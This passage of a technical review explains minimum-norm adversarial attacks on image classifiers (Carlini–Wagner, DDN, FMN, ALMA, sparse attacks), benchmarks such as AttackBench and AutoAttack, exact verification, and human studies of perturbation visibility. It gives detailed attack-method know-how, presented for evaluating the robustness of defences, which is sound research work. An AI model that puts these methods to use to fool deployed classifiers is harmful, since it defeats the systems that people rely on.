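With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above every other logit. This makes the perturbation larger, but the image is more likely to fool other classifiers. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and made adversarial images for one of them. As κ went from 0 to 20, the share of images that also fooled the other network rose steadily to nearly 100%. To fool a distilled network as reliably, they had to raise κ to 40.

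### What the constant does

Suppose an image has a single pixel. Raising it by δ reduces the logit gap between the correct class and the best wrong class from 4 to 4 − 2δ, so the label changes at δ = 2. If the loss had no floor at 0, the attack would minimise

δ² + c · (4 − 2δ)

The minimum is at δ = c, so every constant gives a different answer.

| c | Result without the floor | Result with the floor at 0 |
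|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (correct label) | 1 (correct label) |
| 2 | 2 (on the boundary) | 2 (on the boundary) |
| 5 | 5 (2.5 times too large) | 2 (on the boundary) |

If c is too small, the size term outweighs the misclassification term and the image keeps its correct label. Without a floor on the loss, too large a c pushes the image well past the boundary. The floor prevents this overshoot in principle, since the minimum is on the boundary for every c of 2 or more. A confidence margin of 5 would move that minimum to 4.5.

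A large c still causes trouble when the optimiser takes steps of finite length, because the search spends most of its time far from the boundary. If each step is 0.1 times the gradient and c = 50, the first step takes δ from 0 to 10. The size term then shrinks δ by a fifth at each step, to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on down to 2.10. The next step gives 1.68, where the label is correct again, and the one after that raises δ to 11.3.

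In an image with many pixels, such a jump can also send the search in a poor direction. Carlini and Wagner observed that with a large c the first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, regardless of the perturbation's size, so the search ends at a worse solution.

No single constant suits all images. For a linear classifier, the smallest c that works is 2G/‖w‖₂², where G is the logit gap and w is the gradient difference, as in DeepFool's formula. In the one-pixel example this is 2 · 4/2² = 2. An image with three times the gap and a third of the gradient needs a constant 27 times as large. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best constants for MNIST digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

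Searching for c makes the attack slow. With nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, the attack computed an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours on one graphics card. Fixing c in advance makes the attack faster, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* points out, but less accurate. When Rony and colleagues allowed only 100 steps with a single constant tuned for each dataset, the median L2 size on ImageNet rose from 0.40 to 0.96.

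### DDN

Rony and colleagues avoid the constant by handling the direction and the length of the perturbation separately. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps a radius, which fixes the L2 size of the perturbation at each iteration:

1. Compute the loss gradient at the current image, scale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current image has a wrong label, and otherwise increase it by 5%.
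3. Rescale the new perturbation so that its length equals the radius.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to 8-bit steps.

The attack returns the smallest perturbation it found that changed the label. It uses ordinary cross-entropy as its loss, which causes less trouble than in a penalty method because the attack uses only the gradient's direction.

A two-pixel example, which leaves out rounding, shows how the direction and the radius change together. The gradient points along (1, 0) at the original image and along (0.6, 0.8) at every later image. The closest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1 from the original. The radius starts at 1, and each gradient step has length 1.

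| Iteration | Radius | Changes to the two pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 1.05, 0.00 | correct |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.99, 0.48 | correct |
| 3 | 1.158 | 0.90, 0.73 | wrong |
| 4 | 1.100 | 0.77, 0.78 | wrong |
| 5 | 1.045 | 0.68, 0.79 | wrong |

The first step goes in a poor direction, but each later one turns the perturbation towards the closest point. After five iterations, the perturbation is 4.5% longer than necessary. The sixth radius is 0.993, which is too short to reach the boundary, so the label is correct again and the radius grows. Increasing the radius by 5% and then decreasing it by 5% leaves it 0.25% smaller, so it slowly shrinks as the search moves back and forth across the boundary. The gradient step also shrinks, from 1 to 0.01 over the full run.

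The 5% rate is based on the pixel scale, since a radius that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% each time can reach the level of a single 8-bit step in 100 iterations.

DDN is fast enough to use in adversarial training, where every training step needs new adversarial images. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way. Its accuracy was 87.2% under attacks with perturbations of L2 size up to 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the network from Mądry's group. But Mądry's group trained theirs against L-infinity attacks, so an L2 test favours the DDN network.

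### FMN

DDN's starting radius can be far from the right one. If the boundary is 3.8 away, growth of 5% per iteration takes 28 iterations to get there from 1. If it is 0.1 away, the radius needs about 45 iterations to shrink that far. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, estimates the distance instead. Until it finds a wrong label, it sets

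radius = ‖δ‖ₚ + G / ‖∇G‖_q

The first term is the current size of the perturbation. The second estimates the remaining distance to the boundary by treating the logit gap G as linear, as DeepFool does. The norm q depends on the norm p that the attacker wants to minimise. When p is 2, q is 2; when p is infinity, q is 1; and when p is 1, q is infinity.

Once FMN has found a wrong label, it shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, but by a percentage that falls towards 0.01% during the run, so it can settle closer to the boundary. When FMN shrinks the radius, it also caps it at the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

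FMN treats the radius as an upper limit, whereas DDN always rescales the perturbation to match it exactly. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. For L0, FMN keeps as many of the largest changes as the radius allows and sets the rest to zero.

In the tests, FMN often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 iterations. Its clearest advantage was under L1. With the same settings for every image, its median L1 perturbation size on the MNIST network from Mądry's group was 4.18, compared with 49.83 for the Brendel–Bethge attack and 225.7 for FAB. Under L2, it performed about as well as DDN. Each had the smaller median on three of the seven networks, and they tied on the other.

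### ALMA

DDN and FMN depend on projecting a perturbation onto a given radius, which is easy for common norms but not for an arbitrary distance measure. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, an attack that returns to the penalty form and adjusts the penalty's weight at every iteration.

ALMA measures misclassification by the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. For the goldfish photograph this is (9 − 7)/(9 − 5) = 0.5. If the attack changes the logits to 7 for goldfish, 8 for starfish and 6 for turtle, the measure becomes (7 − 8)/(8 − 6) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves the measure unchanged.

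Call this measure y. The attack minimises the distance plus a penalty P(y) whose slope at y = 0 is the current weight μ. After each iteration, the slope of P at the current y becomes the proposed new weight. A second number, ρ, sets how sharply the penalty curves:

- slope = μ + 2μρy + ½ρ²y² if the label is correct (y ≥ 0)
- slope = μ / (1 − ρy)² if the label is wrong (y < 0)

Both μ and ρ start at 1. The slope is 2.125 at y = 0.5, so the weight μ should rise, and 0.44 at y = −0.5, so it should fall. In its 1,000-iteration version, ALMA moves μ only a tenth of the way to the new value, giving 1.11 or 0.94. Without this smoothing, μ fluctuates more and the perturbation gets larger. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final L2 size from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has not yet found a misclassified image and y has stopped improving.

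Any distance works if an optimiser can follow its gradients. Rony and colleagues use L1, L2, a colour difference formula and LPIPS, a distance learned from human judgements. These distances have very different scales, so their attack, ALMA, chooses its first step to raise the distance by a set amount.

### Searches for few changed pixels

The elastic-net attack, from 2018, adds an L1 term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

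minimise ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · f(x + δ)

After each gradient step, the attack reduces the size of every change by β and sets changes smaller than β to zero. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.03, 0.012 and 0.008 become 0.02, 0.002 and 0. Many pixels therefore return to their original values. The attack still has to search over c. In Rony and colleagues' ALMA tests, newer attacks found smaller L1 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the median was 5.44 for this attack, 3.54 for FMN and 3.69 for ALMA.

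Sigma-zero, from 2024, tries to minimize the number of changed values. This count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where δᵢ is the change to value i. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack also sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the predicted label is wrong and lowers it when the prediction is correct.

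Changing only a few pixels can still be conspicuous, like a white dot on a dark background, because L0 doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. Carlini and Wagner also built an L0 attack, which runs their L2 attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixels that contribute least. On MNIST it changed an average of 16 of the 784 pixels for a random target class. They describe the results as visually noticeable, while almost all of their L2 images looked the same as the originals. Changing 16 pixels from black to white gives an L2 size of 4, more than twice the average of 1.76 for their L2 attack in the same test.

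### Published comparisons from 2018 to 2021

The results in these papers are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks are old and later tests use more attacks. The table below, from the 2018 DDN paper, covers networks trained without adversarial training. Each cell gives the median L2 size of untargeted perturbations, followed by the average number of gradients computed per image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
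|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 rounds of 10,000 | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 round of 100 | 1.64 (100) | 0.162 (91) | 0.959 (48) |
| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

On MNIST, DDN's median perturbation came within 3% of the full Carlini–Wagner attack's, with about 1/540 of the gradients. DDN's median was smaller than Carlini–Wagner's on the other two datasets, but DeepFool's was the smallest on ImageNet. The paper describes 8-bit rounding only for DDN, so the comparison may understate DDN's performance.

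Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean L2 size of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack on the same ImageNet architecture. The DDN paper by Rony and colleagues gives 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The results differ partly because Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 target classes for each photograph and kept the closest result, while Rony and colleagues ran one untargeted attack. The two papers also used different implementations of DeepFool.

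The ALMA paper gives median perturbation sizes averaged over three networks per dataset, two of them adversarially trained, so they are not comparable with the sizes in the table above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 rounds of 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 7,200 to 8,000 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.40 | 0.38 | 100 |
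| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| Fixed-budget attack with binary search | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,300 to 6,100 |

The last row shows a variant of PGD that Rony and colleagues ran repeatedly at different perturbation limits to find the smallest one that worked. It matched or slightly beat every minimum-norm attack in the table, but needed more than five times as many gradients as ALMA. ALMA was also reliable. On MNIST, its 1,000-iteration version succeeded on every image, compared with 96% for FMN. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 40%, mostly because it succeeded on 3% of images for one of the four networks.

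### Tuned and combined searches

FMN has no penalty constant, but its results still depend on settings such as the step size. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation. This reduced FMN's median L2 perturbation size from 1.61 to 1.41 on the ordinary MNIST network and from 1.56 to 0.94 on the most heavily defended one.

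*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes FMN's loss, step-size schedule and update rule interchangeable, so that a tester can automate the search for the best combination. Mura and colleagues also start their tuned version, HO-FMN, with an unlimited radius so that the first steps can search without a size limit. The radius starts to shrink once the image is misclassified.

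Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. A greedy procedure divides a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes) among the attacks. It starts with none selected and repeatedly makes the addition that improves the results most per extra query. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because running them longer rarely shrinks the perturbation.

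They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is the standard test for published defences. Under L2, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under L1, 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat it on 8 of the 13, and 12,000 were enough on all of them.

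## How close the searches come to the true minimum

When an attack changes the label, the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a smaller perturbation may also change the label. Exact solvers can compute the true minimum for small networks, which shows how far off the attacks are. For large networks, researchers can only compare each attack's result with the smallest perturbation that any attack has found.

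### Why attacks overestimate the minimum

An attack may run out of steps while its perturbation is still shrinking. Its gradient may vanish, for example when rounding reduces the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The gradient may also point in useless directions, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscation. A defence that masks gradients can stop the attack from finding adversarial images that still exist close to the original.

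One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Cinà and colleagues tested has a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the logits jump as the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the decision boundary. DeepFool changed the label of every image on this network and FAB changed 98%, but both scored only about 1% on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest perturbations that any attack found. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 96%. An attack can therefore have a success rate near 100% even when its perturbations are far larger than necessary.

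*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that automatically detect some failures from the attack's own run, along with a procedure for applying the matching fixes. Two of the failures it describes were new and affected many popular attack implementations and past evaluations.

### Exact minima on a small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) computes exact minimum distances with Reluplex, a verification program. Given a network, an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial image within that distance or proves that none exists. The search starts from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and repeatedly halves the interval containing the minimum until it is narrower than 0.001.

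The network was tiny, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Ten digits were each attacked towards the nine other labels, which gave 90 searches per norm, and the searches were repeated on an adversarially trained copy of the network. Many searches ran out of time, so the table covers only those that finished.

| Network and norm | Finished | Carlini–Wagner | Exact minimum | Average gap |
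|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six searches finished for L1 on the ordinary network, which is too few to support a conclusion. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average.

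Individual results were often worse, with exact minima 30% or 40% below the attack's. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent getting stuck in a local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent reached it, but starting from random nearby points did not help much. The errors also clustered by image. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's results.

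Running several attacks and keeping the best result reduces the error. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares a pool of strong attacks with an exact solver and reports that the attacks' mean distances were 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. The attack distances and exact distances were strongly correlated, so a tester could correct for part of the remaining error.

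### Mixed-integer verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, the exact solver in that comparison. MIPVerify turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The whole-number variables handle the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output y = max(x, 0) for an input x. If x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear constraints and one binary variable a describe the unit exactly:

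- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x. With k such units, the solver may have to consider up to 2ᵏ combinations of zeros and ones.

When the perturbation limit is small, most units' inputs can't change sign, so those units need no binary variable. The number of remaining units largely determines the running time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units, at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. One averaged 121 units whose inputs could change sign and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

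Their largest network had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. But training had left only about 1,900 units that could change sign, and the network mislabelled 73% of the images before any attack, so the result does not show that the solver could handle an accurate network of that size.

Exact checks also show how often PGD fails to find an adversarial image that exists. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist perturbations up to the stated limit. The last three columns give the share of test images that the network mislabels.

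| L-infinity limit | No attack | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

With a perturbation limit of 0.4, PGD found no adversarial image for about 43% of the correctly classified images that had one within the limit. It failed most often when the smallest adversarial perturbation was only just within the limit. Tjeng and colleagues warn that this suggests a network could be trained to look robust to PGD without being so, by pushing its closest adversarial images out towards the limit.

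### Why exact solvers do not reach large networks

The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Finding a minimum is harder than checking a small fixed limit, because the perturbation isn't known in advance to be small. In *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), searches for the smallest L1 perturbation were manageable only on the smaller MNIST networks.

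Photograph classifiers are far larger than the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. The first layer of a ResNet-50 alone has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 ReLUs, more than seven times as many as their largest network. Their method also requires piecewise-linear layers, so it cannot handle smooth activation functions exactly.

Faster verifiers prove only a lower bound on the minimum, a distance within which no adversarial image exists. The true minimum lies between this bound and the distance an attack finds, but the gap can be wide. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best certified L-infinity bound was less than half the true minimum.

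### The robustness–perturbation curve and the optimality index

On larger networks, a tester can still compare attacks. The robustness–perturbation curve ρ(ε) gives the share of images that a model labels correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to size ε. At ε = 0 it equals the model's ordinary accuracy, and it falls as ε grows. The tester estimates the curve by counting the images for which an attack needed a perturbation larger than ε. The distances an attack finds are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so the estimated curve never lies below the true one.

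AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. The curve through these distances is the attack frontier. The attack optimality index then measures how close a single attack comes to it:

index = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images that the model classifies correctly:

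| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3.50 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.00 |
| Frontier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.25 |

The area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above ε₀ = 6 counted as 6. Attack A scores (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 3.25) = 91% and attack B scores (6 − 4)/(6 − 3.25) = 73%. Attack A's distance of 8 on the last image lowers its score no more than a distance of 6 would.

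A single very robust image can push all the scores towards 100%, so a score of 98% does not mean that the perturbations are 2% too large. If both attacks needed a distance of 60 for a fifth image, ε₀ would rise to 60 and both would score 98.7%, although their results on the first four images would be no better.

The frontier is also only an estimate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes it as the best solution found by any of the tested methods, so if every attack misses a nearby adversarial image, the frontier won't include it.

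### The AttackBench ranking

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. They ran fixed-budget attacks at ten limits on perturbation size, within the same 2,000 queries, to find the smallest limit that worked.

The table shows L2 scores for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks and the average over all five. Each row uses one implementation of the attack.

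| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Masked gradients | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 96.4% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | 37.6% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% | 40.6% |
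| Fast gradient method | 44.3% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 37.9% |

DDN also ranked first under L2 on ImageNet. Under L-infinity, a targeted form of APGD, which tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result, ranked first on both datasets. It scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet.

The averages depend heavily on which networks are included. ALMA had the highest score on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network in the table, but it did poorly on the one with masked gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for far fewer steps than its usual settings allow.

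The last row, a raw-gradient step with a line search, is the closest available measurement of FGV on a newer network. Even on the ordinary network, this method scored less than half as high as DDN, so a good search for the step length does not make up for a poor direction.

Some low scores are due to the software rather than the algorithm. On the ordinary network, one library's Brendel–Bethge attack averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it had not begun to follow the boundary. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's score fell from 91% to 26% in a library that starts the attack from five random points by default, because the extra starts used up the queries.

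### Attack combinations compared with AutoAttack

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, which suggests that combining attacks should bring the estimate closer to the minimum. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, which runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, then Square. Square makes random changes and uses the model's scores but not its gradients.

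AutoAttack tests one limit at a time and does not return a minimum distance, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per network and drew straight lines between the results to estimate its curve. The table shows on how many of the 13 test networks their combination matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard limit, 12,000 queries |
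|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The combination's advantage over AutoAttack is most convincing under L2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at the standard limit of 3.0, while the combination left 15.5%. Under L-infinity, the two methods' scores differed by less than one percentage point on every test network, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at the standard limit. Such small differences could partly come from the straight lines in AutoAttack's curve.

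The combinations contain only attacks that follow gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could make all of them fail at once, a limitation Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack is partly protected because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients.

Extra queries can only lower a model's estimated curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new defence without running more attacks. The comparison with the older defence's measured curve is sound, but that curve is also an upper bound, so the older defence's true curve may be lower.

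### Why rankings change with the limit

Suppose fooling model P takes a perturbation of at least 3 for every image, while fooling model Q takes at least 1 for half the images and at least 6 for the other half. If perturbations are limited to 2, P classifies every image correctly and Q only half of them. If the limit is 4, P gets every image wrong and Q still gets half right, so testing at only one limit would miss that the ranking reverses.

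Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of two CIFAR-10 defences reversed as the L2 limit increased. At the standard limit of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity attacks classified 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. At larger limits, the second network did better. Across the L2 limits they tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

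One proposal is to rank defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust defence on each image. The areas are 3 for P, 3.5 for Q and 4.5 for the imaginary model, so P scores 67% and Q scores 78%. This avoids choosing a perturbation limit, but it ranks Q first even for a user who cares only about perturbations smaller than 3. The ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that came first under L-infinity came 16th under L2.

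### Smallest perturbations on ordinary and adversarially trained models

The true minimum depends on the model as well as the image. Carlini and colleagues showed this with exact minimums, which do not depend on the strength of an attack. In the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both of their networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in seven of the 35, the minimum fell by an average of 12.8%.

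For large networks, only upper bounds on the true minimum are available. The median L2 size of SuperDeepFool's perturbations is 0.09 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.80 for the adversarially trained one. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, perturbations of these sizes would change each value by about 0.06 and 0.5 of an 8-bit step.

Fooling the strongest defences in the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues takes even larger changes. The table shows the highest share of images that any of their 30 networks still classified correctly after 12,000 queries.

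| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 51.7% at 12 | 40.7% at 40 |
| L2 | 77.1% at 0.5 | 31.3% at 3.0 |
| L-infinity | 67.9% at 8/255 | 54.1% at 4/255 |

On the best CIFAR-10 network under L2, the attacks needed perturbations larger than 0.5 for over three-quarters of the images, compared with a median of 0.09 for SuperDeepFool on an ordinary network.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint, scattered changes, so an attack may have to alter features that a person would also use to recognize the image. On a handwritten digit, the perturbation may include part of a stroke from the new class, so a larger perturbation doesn't always look like stronger noise.

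## What people notice in adversarial images

Shrinking the norm of a perturbation without changing its pattern usually makes it less visible, but studies with human observers show that the norm is an unreliable guide for comparing perturbations with different patterns. Visibility also depends on whether the observer has the original image and on what the observer is trying to do.

### Three viewing tasks

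An observer can compare the altered image with the original side by side, look for signs of alteration in a single image, or name the object in it. A perturbation can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four typical cases show.

| Change | Beside the original | Alone | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too faint to see | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Correct |
| Slightly lower contrast | Noticed | Unnoticed | Correct |
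| Obvious noise | Noticed | Noticed | Correct |
| A 9 neatly redrawn as a 4 | Noticed | Unnoticed | Wrong |

The first task is the strictest. Without the original, observers can only judge whether the image looks like an ordinary photograph, so they miss changes that turn one plausible photograph into another. Naming what an image shows depends mostly on large shapes. These stay recognisable under heavy noise, but a few changed pixels in the right place can alter them.

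If nobody can tell an image from its original, it passes all three tasks. An image that passes one of the other tasks may still fail the remaining two. An adversarial image only has to pass the naming task, but claims that a perturbation is imperceptible concern the two tasks other than naming.

### Ratings beside the original

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues had 18 observers rate adversarial images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They made 360 images by applying six attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 ImageNet photographs. The attacks were FGSM, three iterative versions of it (including PGD), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Observers saw each altered image to the right of its original and rated the alteration from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

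The study compared the average ratings with the three common norms and 15 existing image similarity scores. The first column of figures gives each measure's linear correlation with the ratings, after a fitted curve converts the measure to the rating scale. The second shows how closely each measure's ranking of the images matches the observers' ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
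|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD, the best measure, uses one method for barely visible distortions and another for obvious ones. The 12 scores left out of the table have correlations ranging from 0.835 to 0.942.

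Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility. Their results support this for L-infinity but not for L2, which has a higher linear correlation than seven of the 15 similarity scores and a higher rank correlation than SSIM. For images of equal size, PSNR is the L2 size on a logarithmic scale, so the two have the same rank correlation. PSNR's higher linear correlation therefore comes from the logarithmic scale, not from modelling human vision.

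The wide range of attack strengths raises all these correlations. The largest FGSM step was 200 times the smallest, and almost any measure can distinguish such extremes. The ratings also can't show which attack is least visible when the attacks succeed equally often, because the researchers chose the strengths to cover the whole rating scale.

DeepFool was the exception. Its perturbations were hard to adjust and often undetectable, so its images were rated between 4.5 and 5 more often than in any other part of the scale. They were rated this highly even though the weakest setting extended the perturbation by 25% instead of the usual 2%.

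### The point at which people notice a change

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time. They stopped when the image first looked different, and could go back to the original to check.

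The researchers recruited 68 people online. Four of the 34 trials tested attention with a photograph that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of them, which left 42 participants.

Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns. Two came from FGSM and PGD attacks on the Inception v3 network. The other eight moved selected pixel values by equal amounts towards mid-grey, for example in a central rectangle, at scattered points or around the animal's eyes.

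If people judged differences by a norm, every pattern would become noticeable at the same norm. Instead, the thresholds varied widely:

| Photograph and norm | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, L1 | FGSM: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw, L2 | PGD: 1,049 | Every value towards mid-grey: 4,402 |
| Cat, L-infinity | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

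The FGSM threshold is an average change of about 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale across the 268,203 values in each photograph. For the macaw, the typical change was about 2 steps for the PGD noise and 8.5 steps for the shift towards mid-grey. People therefore noticed the noise at less than a quarter of the L2 size at which they noticed the smooth loss of contrast.

Another comparison rules out the whole family of norms as measures of how noticeable a change is. Two patterns on the cat each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so they are equally large under every norm. Participants noticed the changes at a median of 37 steps when the values were around the eyes and 62 steps when they were scattered over the picture. Colour also mattered. On the panda, participants noticed changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels at 31 steps, and changes to only the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5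 steps.

SSIM did not give a single threshold for noticeable changes either. On the panda, FGSM images and images shifted towards mid-grey had clearly different SSIM scores when the changes were barely noticeable. A fixed PASS threshold, such as the 0.95 that Rozsa and colleagues used for faces, may therefore allow visible changes of one kind while rejecting invisible changes of another.

A distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3 also failed. On the macaw, the median distance at the threshold was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. PGD was designed to disturb that network, so it changed the network's features a lot before people noticed any distortion.

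Of the measures tested, the norm with p = 3 best approximated what people notice. It gives large single changes more weight than L2 does. Sen and colleagues chose it because its distances had the smallest spread after each was divided by the size of the photograph in the same measure. This method favours measures that give small values overall, so the case for p = 3 is weaker than the case against using any norm. The study used only three photographs, and most of its patterns were artificial.

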